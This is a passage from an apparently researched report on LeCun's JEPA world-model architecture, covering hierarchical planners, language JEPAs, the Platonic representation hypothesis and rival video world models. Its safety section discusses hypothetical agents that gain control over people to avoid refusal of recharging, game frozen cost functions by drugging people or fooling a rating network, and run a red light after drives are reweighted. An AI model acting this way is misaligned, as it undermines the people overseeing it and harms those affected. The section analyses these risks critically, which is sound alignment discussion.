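| Real arm, pick up and place a box | 0 | 60 |
| Real arm, open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55 | 78 |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17 | 61 |
| Unfamiliar maze, 9 to 12 squares | 84 | 95 |
| Unfamiliar maze, 13 to 16 squares | 44 | 83 |

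The first row is the most important. In 2025, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a cup, but only because a person supplied photographs of the intermediate stages. Given only the final photograph, it failed in all 50 trials. HWM's upper level produced the intermediate goals itself, doing the part of the planning that a person had done before. π0.5-DROID, a leading robot policy that takes its goals in words, scored 68% with the cup and 36% with the box, but this is only a loose comparison because the kinds of goal differ.

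HWM's upper level also made better long-range predictions. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower level had to chain up to 16 predictions, while the upper level needed one and was more accurate beyond about a second and a half. But the robot's upper level learned from clips of at most four seconds, so "long-horizon" here refers to a much shorter time than a trip to Paris would take.

Adding a level can also make planning worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) froze LeWM and trained an upper level on top of it. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. The lower level succeeded 73.3% of the time when given real intermediate states from a recording, so it wasn't the main problem.

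The problem was how the upper level chose its subgoals. When the researchers gave it macro-actions from a real run, its two successive predictions had errors of 0.081 and 0.216. With the macro-actions that its own search selected, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. The model predicted that the selected plan would end almost exactly at the goal, but the plan's first subgoal was a poor target for the lower level. The search had found combinations of numbers that no real series of movements would produce, and the model's predictions for them made the plan look better than it was.

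Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to macro-actions similar to those in the training data. This raised success to 64.0% at 50 steps, as long as the agent kept to its original list of subgoals. At 75 steps, the agent did better by replanning and reached 32.7%, compared with 18.0% for plain LeWM. HWM reached 61% at that distance with a larger model, and it also limits its search using statistics from training.

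Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, came closest to the 2022 design. Their system, which LeCun co-authored, gives each level its own embeddings and trains up to four levels together. To check progress towards a subgoal, the lower level translates its own prediction into the upper level's embedding and minimises

$$\|E^{(2)}(\hat z^{(1)}) - \hat z^{(2)}\|^2,$$

where $\hat z^{(1)}$ is the lower level's prediction, $E^{(2)}$ the upper level's encoder and $\hat z^{(2)}$ the subgoal. Details that the upper level ignores therefore don't count against the plan.

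The largest gain was in a simulated maze that a four-legged robot navigates using images. Success rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which is the kind of abstraction LeCun predicted. When Zhang and colleagues used only the top level's distance measure and planned at a single level, the three-level model succeeded 22% of the time. When all levels shared one embedding, as in HWM, the three-level success rate was a little over half that of the full system. Most of the gain seems to require both planning at several levels and giving each level its own embedding.

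Results were weaker where the robot handled objects. On Push-T and a cube task, the levels hardly differed in what they represented, apparently because everything in those scenes changes at similar speeds. The three-level model did badly on Push-T, probably because it had too little usable training data. Each training clip has to fit inside one recording, and Push-T recordings are so short that the three-level model could use only 58% as many transitions as LeWM, and the four-level model only 14%.

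This problem would get much worse at the scale of a journey. Each level of H-JEPA usually doubles the length of a step, so going from half-second steps to hour-long ones would take 13 levels above the bottom one. Engineers could increase the step length more at each level, but the top level would still need unbroken recordings of many whole journeys, including the actions taken.

Real scenes caused a different failure. In video from Droid, the room and lighting change between recordings. The encoder learned to identify the room and ignored the arm, so planning failed completely. Adding a loss that forces the embeddings to encode the action fixed this, and adding a second level improved the plans further. However, the researchers only measured how closely each planned path matched the path a human operator had taken, and did not test the plans on a physical robot.

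### Memory, skills and the configurator

The memory in LeCun's design compares a query with stored keys, turns the similarities into weights and returns a weighted average of the stored values. For example, if the query describes the present situation, and the memory gives a weight of 0.9 to a past situation that led to a cost of 10 and 0.1 to one that led to a cost of 2, it returns 9.2. The memory can therefore learn from a single event. LeCun suggests key-value memory networks, a 2016 design, as a possible basis.

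H-JEPA has no such memory. Each of its levels receives a limited number of recent embeddings, and the driving model of Zhu and colleagues uses a short window of past frames. That is enough for a maze or a few seconds of traffic, but an agent that left its bag in a locker at noon would have no record of it by evening. These systems also have no fixed drives, so a memory would have no costs to store for a critic to learn from.

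These systems also do not learn where one stage of a task ends and the next begins. H-JEPA's levels use fixed intervals, which would suit a journey badly, since boarding a train takes a minute and riding it takes two hours. The block-stacking planner of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues plans in complete skills, but only because its demonstrations had already been divided into skills. Its hand-written labels worked better than learned codes largely because they came with rules that specified which actions were possible, such as not moving a block with another on top. Caselli and colleagues also got better plans by excluding unrealistic actions. Knowing which actions are possible may matter as much as predicting their results.

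LeCun gives the configurator the broadest job of any module but describes it the most vaguely. On the way to Paris, it would have to direct perception to the departure board, set the weights in the cost function and make catching the train the current subgoal. In H-JEPA and HWM, researchers do this work by choosing the number of levels, the planning horizons and the goal photograph. LeCun gives a training loss for the critic, but for the configurator he says only that it adjusts the other modules' parameters and attention. Even that was tentative in Meta AI's summary of the proposal, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, where the configurator works "possibly by modulating" parameters.

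### Does the cost module make the system safe?

LeCun has presented this architecture as a way to make AI safe and steerable, arguing that the agent can pursue only the goals it is given. The agent acts only to reduce a cost function, and engineers write the drives that define this function. Learning can't change these drives, a restriction he considers necessary to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour.

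Today's planners behave this way, and the driving model shows why that isn't enough. Its only objective is to match a photograph taken further along the road. In tests on 12,146 scenes, its best version scored 86.5 for driving quality, but 72.9 once the score included safety. Any imperfect driver would lose points for safety, but this planner's objective penalized a collision only if it made the final view differ from the photograph.

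Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that writing the drives is the whole difficulty. He accepts that the design could lead to a controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves that problem. LeCun's paper covers the social drives in a few phrases, such as finding human pain unpleasant, but more than half of its main text is about the world model, according to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*.

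Some of the drives LeCun lists could work against human control. A capable robot penalized for a low battery might predict that people will sometimes refuse to recharge it, and could lower its expected cost by making sure they can't refuse. Curiosity and the avoidance of pain raise the same problem. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not solve the problem, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more power and without interference, and because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all.

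Drives meant to make the agent kind are hard to specify. In one approach Byrnes imagines, people rate video frames for how happy the humans in them are. Engineers then train a network on the ratings and freeze it inside the cost module. An agent could get an excellent score by keeping people drugged and grateful, or by making films with strange textures that fool the network. The critic could make similar mistakes about unfamiliar plans. The planner searches for whatever scores best, so it would tend to find such errors.

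There is already small-scale evidence for that last step. The search in *Mind the Gap* selected subgoals that looked good only because the model was wrong about them, and Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 game-playing agent exploited flaws in its simulation. Neither system sought power, which remains a prediction about much more capable agents. But it would be unwise to assume that a frozen cost function will keep its intended meaning under a strong search.

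Freezing the drives also offers only limited protection. They take the agent's embeddings as input, so if the encoder keeps learning, a number that once represented the battery level may come to represent something else. The configurator can also change each drive's weight. Suppose that running a red light would reduce the agent's cost by 2 by getting it to the station sooner, but would add a danger penalty of 5. With a weight of 1 on danger, the agent waits. If the configurator lowers that weight to 0.3, the penalty falls to 1.5 and the agent runs the light, even though the drive itself hasn't changed.

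LeCun has publicly answered such worries only in general terms. He expects alignment to be manageable and easier than many people claim, but calls the question speculative until there is a design for human-level AI. He has also argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, but this doesn't address the battery example, in which the robot seeks control only to stay charged. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes by another writer, suggests changes to the architecture.

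The design has one real advantage in that engineers would know where the goals are and could inspect, test and rewrite them. That makes the system easier to correct while people are still in charge of it, but engineers would still have to decide what the goals should be.

### Which gaps look like engineering

Several of the missing parts seem to require ordinary but slow engineering. Researchers can run H-JEPA on a physical robot, collect longer recordings and add a type of memory that has existed for a decade. Zhang and colleagues also propose aligning the top level's embeddings with language, so that a person could set a goal by typing "be in the Paris office by three" instead of supplying a photograph of the arrival.

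Variable-length steps, multiple futures and learning from ordinary video are harder, but there are candidate methods to try for each. Ordinary video has no record of actions, but learning from it would matter a great deal because nobody has motor logs of thousands of train journeys.

LeCun's 2022 paper does not explain how an agent's configurator could learn to divide an unfamiliar task into stages and set the agent's priorities for each, and more data would not supply a method. For the fixed drives, the paper gives examples of what people might want but no way to check that a cost function captures it. The autonomous agent LeCun described would need both the method and the check, though a warehouse robot could manage without them because its owners can fix the task and fence off the floor.

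## Whether the architecture can handle language and abstract reasoning

A world model would have to produce text to fully replace language models, though not to control a warehouse robot. Researchers have begun applying JEPAs to text, mostly by matching sentences to pictures or by adding a second objective to a language model's training. None of the systems below produces text without a language model or a separate text decoder, and part of the difficulty comes from how a JEPA predicts.

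### One prediction, many right words

In the sentence "she put the cup on the ...", the next word could be "table", "shelf" or "floor". A language model can give each word a probability, but a JEPA trained with squared error has to predict an average of their embeddings. If the embedding of "table" were 1 and that of "floor" were −1, and both were equally likely, the best prediction would be 0, which represents neither word. The squared error would then be 1 however long the training lasted, unless the encoder gave both words the same embedding.

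Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that this is why JEPAs have done well with images, video and sound but haven't become a standard way to train text encoders. If $x$ is the visible text and $z$ the embedding of the hidden part, the loss splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\|P(x)-z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|P(x)-\mathbb{E}[z\mid x]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x).$$

A better predictor shrinks only the first term. To shrink the second, the encoder has to give plausible words more similar representations. An encoder loses little by ignoring the leaves outside a window, but in text the word that is hard to predict is often central to what the sentence means.

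Dinh and Vo trained an image JEPA on 100,000 photographs and a text JEPA on 100,000 English sentences, using the same schedule. The image model trained smoothly. The text model became unstable partway through and then collapsed, and the same thing happened with five different samples of sentences. They also trained a text JEPA on 3 million sentences, froze it and tested its embeddings on two tasks. It scored 50.0% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones and 33.3% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, both at chance level. BERT, an older kind of model that assigns probabilities to the hidden words themselves, scored 81.9% and 59.7% after training on the same sentences.

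These were small models that relied mainly on a slowly updated target encoder to prevent collapse. VICReg, which penalises collapse directly and compares two damaged copies of a sentence, reached 63.1% and 43.9% in the same tests, so the choice of method matters. Dinh and Vo don't rule out a JEPA for text, but they conclude that it has to keep several plausible completions distinct, for example by predicting a distribution.

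### VL-JEPA: predicting what an answer means

Another way around the problem is to predict the meaning of a whole answer. In *VL-JEPA*, Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025) built a model that takes a video and a question and predicts the embedding of the answer. They give the example of asking what will happen if someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right but share no words, so a model that learns to produce tokens has to treat them as separate targets. A good text encoder gives them similar embeddings, so one prediction can serve for both.

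The video encoder is a frozen V-JEPA 2. During training, a text encoder turns the correct answer into an embedding. The loss pulls the model's predicted embedding towards it and pushes the prediction away from the embeddings of other answers in the batch, which prevents collapse. A decoder turns the predicted embedding into words only when someone needs to read them. On videos of people doing practical tasks, decoding only when the embedding changed matched the quality of decoding once a second, with about 2.85 times fewer decodings.

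Chen and colleagues also compared VL-JEPA with a conventional model that predicts tokens, using the same frozen image encoder, data and number of training steps. After 500,000 examples, the two performed about equally. After 15 million, VL-JEPA had the right label among its top five predictions 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the conventional model. It also scored 14.8 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 7.1, and had half as many trainable parameters. However, both systems started from layers of Llama 3.2, a language model, so neither learned language from scratch. VL-JEPA's targets also came from a text encoder that others had already trained.

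The most interesting result for LeCun's larger design is that VL-JEPA's advantage grew when it predicted further ahead. In the kitchen videos, the full VL-JEPA had the right action among its five guesses 11.7% of the time when that action was ten seconds away, compared with 7.1% for V-JEPA 2 with an encoder of the same size. At one second, the gap was proportionally much smaller, 34.2% against 32.7%. This fits his idea that abstract descriptions stay predictable for longer than detailed ones, although a model whose five guesses all miss almost nine times in ten is not yet much use for planning.

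VL-JEPA provides little evidence about reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested question answering on four benchmarks they chose because they depend more on perception than on knowledge and reasoning. The model picked from a list of candidate answers and did about as well as InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, two model families from 2023. In another test, the model was given a scene before and after an action and had to pick which of four clips showed the action. It was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 52.0% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o had only written captions, and both comparison models are now old.

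### LLM-JEPA: a second objective for a language model

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, kept the language model and added a JEPA loss to its training. Their method needs pairs of texts that express the same thing in different ways, such as a description of a text pattern in English and the regular expression (a compact search code) that matches it. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\, d\big(P(E(\text{description})),\, E(\text{code})\big).$$

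The language model is the encoder, and its internal state after the last token of a text is the embedding. It also acts as the predictor by processing a few marker tokens added to the end of the description. The distance $d$ is based on the angle between the predicted embedding and the code's actual embedding. The model still learns to write the code token by token, but it also learns to predict the code's embedding from the description.

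The table gives accuracy in percent after fine-tuning, a short round of further training on one task.

| Model | Task | Next-token loss only | With JEPA loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Regular expressions | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Database queries (Spider) | 47.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Regular expressions | 33.7 | 43.1 |
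| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Regular expressions | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | Regular expressions | 87.3 | 87.8 |

The gains are largest where the ordinary model was weak and close to zero where it was strong. The new method also needs about three times as much computation, and Huang and colleagues report the best result from up to 20 settings of its two extra hyperparameters, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. Nobody can tell from models of this size whether the extra loss would help a leading language model.

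One experiment shows that the method is far from replacing next-token prediction. When Huang and colleagues trained the model on the JEPA loss alone, it produced only empty output. Accuracy was 45.8% when the next-token loss had a tenth of the JEPA loss's weight, and 70.4% when the two had equal weight. They conclude that the JEPA loss works mainly as a regulariser, improving what the model learns from next-token prediction.

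The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) calls the need for pairs the method's primary limit. Code often comes with a description, but most prose has no second version. *DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) avoids the problem for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several rounds. It makes both views from one text by masking different amounts of it. This uses a third less training computation than LLM-JEPA and adds 1.8 percentage points on GSM8K. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) report further gains from replaying stored training pairs, and they warn that closely matched embeddings don't necessarily lead to accurate predictions.

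### Two encoders, one world

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as networks grow, those trained on pictures and those trained on text come to represent the world in the same way. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) set out to prove a version of this hypothesis in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*.

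Their theorem starts from a world with a finite number of states, such as all the ways a cup could stand on a table. A camera turns each state $z$ into a picture and a writer turns it into a sentence, and no two states share a picture or a sentence. One JEPA learns from pairs of pictures and another from pairs of sentences, and the pairs join the same states equally often in both. If the training problem has only one best solution apart from rotations, then

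$$E_{\text{image}}(\text{picture of } z) = Q\, E_{\text{text}}(\text{sentence about } z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

where $Q$ turns or mirrors the whole cloud of embeddings without changing any distance within it. The proof is short. Pictures and sentences are only two ways of labelling the same states, so the two networks are solving the same problem and reach the same answer.

In practice, many sentences can describe one scene, and the result then depends on what the training pairs have in common. Balestriero and LeCun call a pair "good views" if it consists of two observations of one scene, such as two people's captions for the same photograph. Two damaged copies of one caption are "bad views", because they share that caption's wording as well as its subject. An encoder that learns from bad views spends part of its embedding on the wording, which no picture can match. If $\rho$ is the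 share of a $k$-number embedding that the scene explains, the squared error after the best rotation is at least

$$2k\,(1-\rho_{\min}),$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the lower of the two encoders' shares. With 32 numbers, the scene explained 80% of a good-view model's embedding and 61% of a next-token model's, which gives minimum errors of 12.6 and 25.1. The errors against an image encoder were actually 33.5 and 40.3, on a scale where unrelated embeddings would give 64. So wording accounts for only part of the mismatch.

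Next-token prediction fits into this scheme as well. If $h$ is the embedding of the text so far and $w_v$ that of a possible next token $v$, the usual loss for the correct token $y$ is

$$-\,h\cdot w_y + \log\sum_v e^{h\cdot w_v}.$$

The first term pulls the text towards its actual continuation, and the second stops the model from giving every token a high score, much as a penalty on collapse would. The text and its continuation come from the same document, so they count as bad views. Balestriero and LeCun therefore expect language models to match image encoders less well, but they treat this as a prediction to test, not as part of the theorem.

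The test used 1,024 captioned pictures. It compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours, according to DINOv2, with its caption's ten nearest neighbours, according to a text model. The score is the average share of neighbours in common, and chance would give about 0.01.

| Text model | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views, 109 million parameters | Texts of 940 million web images | 0.184 |
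| Next-token model, 109 million | The same texts | 0.111 |
| JEPA with bad views, 109 million | The same texts | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | General text | 0.154 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | General text | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 400 million pairs of images and text | 0.124 |

The small JEPA therefore agrees with DINOv2 better than a language model 660 times its size does. It also takes far less training. A good-view JEPA scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while the next-token model scored 0.111 after 900 million, or 42 times as many. Balestriero and LeCun didn't score the next-token model at any earlier point, so it may have reached that level sooner. Each good-view sample also contains three texts, so the next-token model trained on only 14 times as many tokens.

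These results also qualify Dinh and Vo's conclusion. The bad-view JEPA learned from damaged text too, but it didn't collapse. It used SIGReg and compared embeddings of whole texts instead of predicting the embedding of each missing word.

### How much the Platonic result proves

The texts are the biggest problem with the comparison to large language models. Each web image came with three texts, two of them written by an image-captioning model. That model uses CLIP to process images, and CLIP learned from matched images and text, so the text JEPA benefited indirectly from extensive visual training. In a smaller experiment with about 2 million images, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the machine captions with paraphrases by a text-only language model, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060, well below Qwen2.5-72B's 0.154.

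The comparison between good and bad views doesn't depend on the captioner in the same way, because both models can receive identical texts. But the gain from good views varies a lot with the texts used. With all three texts for 50 million images, good views scored 0.125 and bad views 0.063. With only the two machine captions, the scores were 0.096 and 0.092. Literal descriptions of a picture apparently account for much of the score on this benchmark, although good views still clearly helped in finding the right caption for a photograph.

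Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects to the theorem itself. Suppose the world has three equally likely states, in which the cup is upright, tipped or broken, and every training pair shows the same state twice. An encoder that outputs a single number could assign the states 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another could assign 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both encoders give both members of every pair the same embedding, so their prediction error is zero, and both have the required average and spread. Yet the two encoders' embeddings are uncorrelated, and no rotation turns one set into the other. The theorem assumes this can't happen, and Li shows that with same-state pairs it generally can.

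The theorem's formal statement allows it to hold if some pairs join different but related states, such as a cup standing upright and one starting to tip. But the paper's main example of good views is two captions of one photograph, which describe the same state. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly, and that real training relies on the network's own tendencies, such as giving similar sentences similar embeddings. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which training pairs work better. That seems right, and it makes the practical finding more secure than the proof.

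Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of language ability. The benchmark measures whether captions have the same neighbours as pictures, and the 109-million-parameter JEPA can't write captions. To demonstrate image captioning, Balestriero and LeCun passed embeddings to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a next-token language model, which wrote the captions. Contracts and proofs have no photographs to align with, so training on them would require another source of paired views, perhaps two proofs of one theorem or two programs that do the same thing, and such pairs are much scarcer than captions.

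### World models inside language models

Language models may also already have some of what JEPAs are meant to provide. The classic evidence is Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style network from 2022. Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in games of Othello. It received only lists of moves, with no board or rules, and learned to choose legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained other small networks to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and these made few mistakes. When the researchers changed that activity to encode a different board, Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using its internal board to choose moves. Neel Nanda later found that the board was easier to read as "my pieces" and "your pieces" than as black and white.

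In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the Othello work with seven language models of different designs and found that the models learned similar board features. In Balestriero and LeCun's own table, the neighbourhoods of Qwen2.5-72B, which was trained on text, agree with those of an image encoder about 15 times as often as chance, and more often than those of CLIP's text encoder do. ARC Prize's finding that GPT-6 Astra worked out compact rules for unfamiliar games supports the same conclusion, although Astra's training included much more than next-token prediction.

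The best evidence on the other side comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues. In 2024 they trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist, and it failed when it had to take detours. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained another network on planetary orbits. It predicted positions very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it produced different, nonsensical laws for different samples instead of Newton's law of gravity. They also found that a network trained on Othello tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces differed.

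Next-token training can therefore produce an internal world model, but the model tends to be only good enough to predict the next token. LeCun is wrong if he means that predicting text can't teach a network anything about the state of a world, but he has a stronger case if he means that this knowledge may fail when the task changes. However, Vafa's networks were small and specialised, so their failures don't show that a model trained on much of the internet has the same gaps. JEPAs have a similar weakness, since their encoders can leave out physical facts that a planner needs.

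Language models and JEPAs may also be more alike inside than their training suggests. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) compare a language model's lower layers, which combine pieces of words into concepts, to a JEPA's encoder. They compare the middle and upper layers, which work with those concepts, to the JEPA's predictor. The analogy doesn't prove anything about what the layers represent, but if it is roughly right, a language model already does much of its reasoning in embeddings and turns the result into a token at the end.

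### What would count as doing the job

To do a language model's job, a JEPA would have to work out the content of an answer in its embeddings and use the decoder only to put that content into words. One check is to keep the same decoder and replace the JEPA's predictions with those of a weaker model. If the answers stayed as good, the decoder would be doing the reasoning. The risk is clear in the captioner that uses Qwen, because a capable language model can write a plausible sentence from very little information.

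The embeddings would also have to preserve exact details. Treating "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" as nearly the same is useful for describing a video, but in a proof the two statements could have different consequences. In a program, one wrong character can stop it from working. Programming and mathematics are therefore harder tests than captioning, and easier to score.

Mathematics suits LeCun's kind of planning in one respect, because the state could be what remains to be proved, an action could be a proof step, and a JEPA could predict what would remain after each step. However, a proof checker already computes this exactly, so a JEPA would help only if it were faster or could predict many steps ahead.

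A convincing experiment could use models much smaller than GPT-6 Astra. Researchers could train a JEPA and a next-token model on the same text with the same amount of computation, give both the same small decoder, and compare them on unseen programs and proofs, then repeat the comparison at several model sizes. If the JEPA's scores rose faster with size, that would be better evidence for full replacement than any alignment score, even if the largest JEPA tested was still far behind the leading language models.

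## Other kinds of world model and the language-model companies' own

World models could succeed without JEPA, and most of the field works on other designs. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* counted 163 papers up to June 2026 that built a world model that responds to some input. Of these, 63 used diffusion, the technique behind most video generators, and five used a JEPA. The survey undercounts JEPA research because it left out encoders that take no action as input, but the imbalance is still large.

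### Video that responds to a push

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged data. During training, a program mixes a real clip $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon,$$

and a network learns to estimate the clean clip from the noisy one. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step.

OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo clean up a whole clip at once. That rules out a push halfway through, because the model has to draw the later frames before anyone has decided how to push, as Odyssey, a start-up that builds world models, points out. An interactive model instead generates one short piece of video at a time. If $v_t$ is a piece and $a_t$ the user's action, then

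$$p(v_1,\dots,v_T \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(v_t \mid v_1,\dots,v_{t-1},\, a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

This makes the model autoregressive, like a language model, with a few rounds of noise removal inside each piece. Errors can therefore build up from one piece to the next.

Odyssey-3, which the company opened to the public in October 2026, works this way. *Odyssey-3 генерирует физику в реальном времени* (2026) lists its training data as internet video with descriptions of events, recordings of computer games with time-stamped key presses and mouse movements, and simulations of colliding solid objects. Unlike ordinary video, the game recordings show which action led to which change on the screen.

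Google DeepMind's Genie models put more weight on exploration. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that turns a text prompt into a scene a user can move through at 24 frames a second. Genie 4, from October 2026, adds sound and lets the user change the weather or introduce a character by typing. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, objects can still change or drift, especially in long sessions or when the user moves around. Runway, a video company, has a similar model called GWM Worlds 2.

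Nvidia's Cosmos 3, from June 2026, joins two networks that Nvidia calls towers. The "reasoner", a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), interprets the scene. It guides the "generator", a diffusion model that produces video and robot movements. Given a push and a picture of a cup, the system can produce a video of the result. It can also infer the push from the video, or produce a robot's movements from a picture and an instruction.

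### Scenes in three dimensions

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded World Labs, whose first product, Marble, turns a picture or a description into a 3D scene that users can download. According to VentureBeat, Marble represents the scene as a "Gaussian splat", millions of tiny particles that together define shapes and lighting. Because the scene is saved as a file, a cup behind a kettle is still there when the camera returns to it, whereas in Genie 4 it might not be.

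But Marble's stored scenes don't predict what happens when something is pushed. To find out, the user has to load the scene into a separate physics engine, whose rules programmers wrote. Marble is therefore a world model only in the broad sense that it represents the world. Its successor, Atlas, may do more. ITPro's *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (2026) reports that World Labs trained Atlas, released in September 2026, from scratch on text, images, video and 3D together.

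### Practising in a simulator, or copying people

Dreamer 4 builds on the idea behind Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging agent, which learned to play inside its own model's "dream". Its developers train a world model of Minecraft, then use reinforcement learning to train an agent entirely inside that model. Because the agent learns a policy during training, it can act at once, without searching for a plan before every action as V-JEPA 2-AC must.

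According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Dreamer 4 clearly outperformed VPT, an OpenAI agent that also learned Minecraft from recordings, while using 100 times less data. It also beat vision-language models that its developers had fine-tuned to imitate players. This favors world models over language models, though Minecraft is a single game with simple physics. Earlier Dreamers have worked on a wider range of tasks. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 without manual tuning, and another version learned on a physical robot. Their embeddings include a random component, so they can represent several possible futures, which most JEPAs can't.

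Vision-language-action models start from the opposite end. Engineers take a vision-language model that has already learned from the web and train it further on recordings of robots, each with camera images, an instruction and the movements that followed. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, treated movements as words. It divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and learned to output the number of a step as a token. If the gripper can shift between 5 cm left and 5 cm right, "2 cm right" becomes

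$$\frac{2+5}{10} \times 256 \approx 179.$$

Later models often generate a short series of exact movements by a process close to diffusion. Either way, the model goes straight from what it sees to what it does, without predicting the result. This makes it fast, and people can give it goals in words instead of photographs. But it has no forecast to check before it moves, and it mostly needs people to demonstrate the work first. π0.5-DROID is a model of this type. It did about as well as the two-level JEPA planner with a cup and much worse with a box.

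### Is predicting pixels a waste?

When OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024, LeCun argued that generating pixels is a wasteful way to model the world for action, and that realistic video does not show an understanding of physics. He wrote that a video generator only has to produce one plausible clip, while a system that acts has to represent what could follow from a particular action, which is much harder.

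He seems to be right about waste. A frame at Genie 3's resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million colour values, while LeWM plans with 192 numbers per frame. However, most video generators also compress frames into embeddings before predicting, though unlike a JEPA's, their embeddings must keep enough detail to redraw the picture. That requirement can slow planning, as when an earlier version of Cosmos took four minutes over an action that V-JEPA 2-AC planned in 16 seconds.

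Companies whose models predict pixels reply that the task forces a model to learn more than appearances. Odyssey's *The Dawn of a World Simulator* compares it to predicting text. What follows "=" alone is unpredictable, but what follows "2+3=" is almost certain, so learning addition improves a model's predictions when it sees enough context. In the paper's video example, someone starts running a bath and leaves. To predict what a camera would show when that person returns, a model has to keep track of the water while it is out of view.

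This is a good argument that predicting pixels can teach physics, but not that it will do so efficiently. The training loss counts an error in the wallpaper the same as an error in the water level, and the wallpaper usually covers more of the picture. Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned physics. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted the positions of planets very accurately without learning the law of gravity.

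Pixels have a practical advantage, though, because anyone can watch a predicted video and see that a cup passed through a table. Finding the same mistake in an embedding requires training another network to read it. Neither the video nor the embedding gives the cup's weight or speed, which a robot's engineers may need. Only 6 of the 163 papers in *From Generation to Simulation* describe a way to query the state of objects or physical quantities while the model runs.

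Pixel models are also further along as products. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to train its self-driving cars, Google offers Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States, and Odyssey runs a free demonstration. So far, these uses show that generated video is useful for training and entertainment, but they are little evidence of whether a robot should use it to choose its actions.

### How accurate is the physics?

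The most useful public test compares generated video with film of real experiments. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrects an older benchmark of 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets. The experimenters filmed each one from three angles, then repeated it. A model receives a description and either the first three seconds of film or only the frame at the three-second mark, and has to generate the next five seconds.

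Three measures compare the real and generated motion: where it happens, where and when it happens, and where and how strongly it happens. A fourth is the average squared error of the pixels. If $v$ is the model's result on a measure and $r$ is the result of the repeated real experiment, the score for one test is

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{error}}}{v_{\text{error}}}\right) + \sum_{\text{motion}} \min\left(1, \frac{v}{r}\right)\right].$$

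If the motion in two real takes of the same experiment overlaps by 0.6, and the motion in the model's video overlaps with the first take by 0.3, the model scores 50% on that measure. A score of 100% means the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

Odyssey announced in October 2026 that Odyssey-3 Pro had scored 66.1, the highest published result. Inc. Russia reports that the figure came from a single run in which the company generated eight videos for each task and a selection method chose one. The benchmark's rules require four runs and a standard deviation for a record. Without selection, the model averaged 63.37 over four runs.

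By comparison, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5% for its own model, the best of 17 in a September comparison, but those models saw only one frame. *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025) reports that an older video model, MAGI-1, scored 56.31 on the original version of the benchmark with three seconds of film and 30.23 with one frame. Most or all of Odyssey-3's lead over the *StrucPhysVideo* model could therefore come from having seen the start of the motion.

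| Version of the test | Model | Input | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
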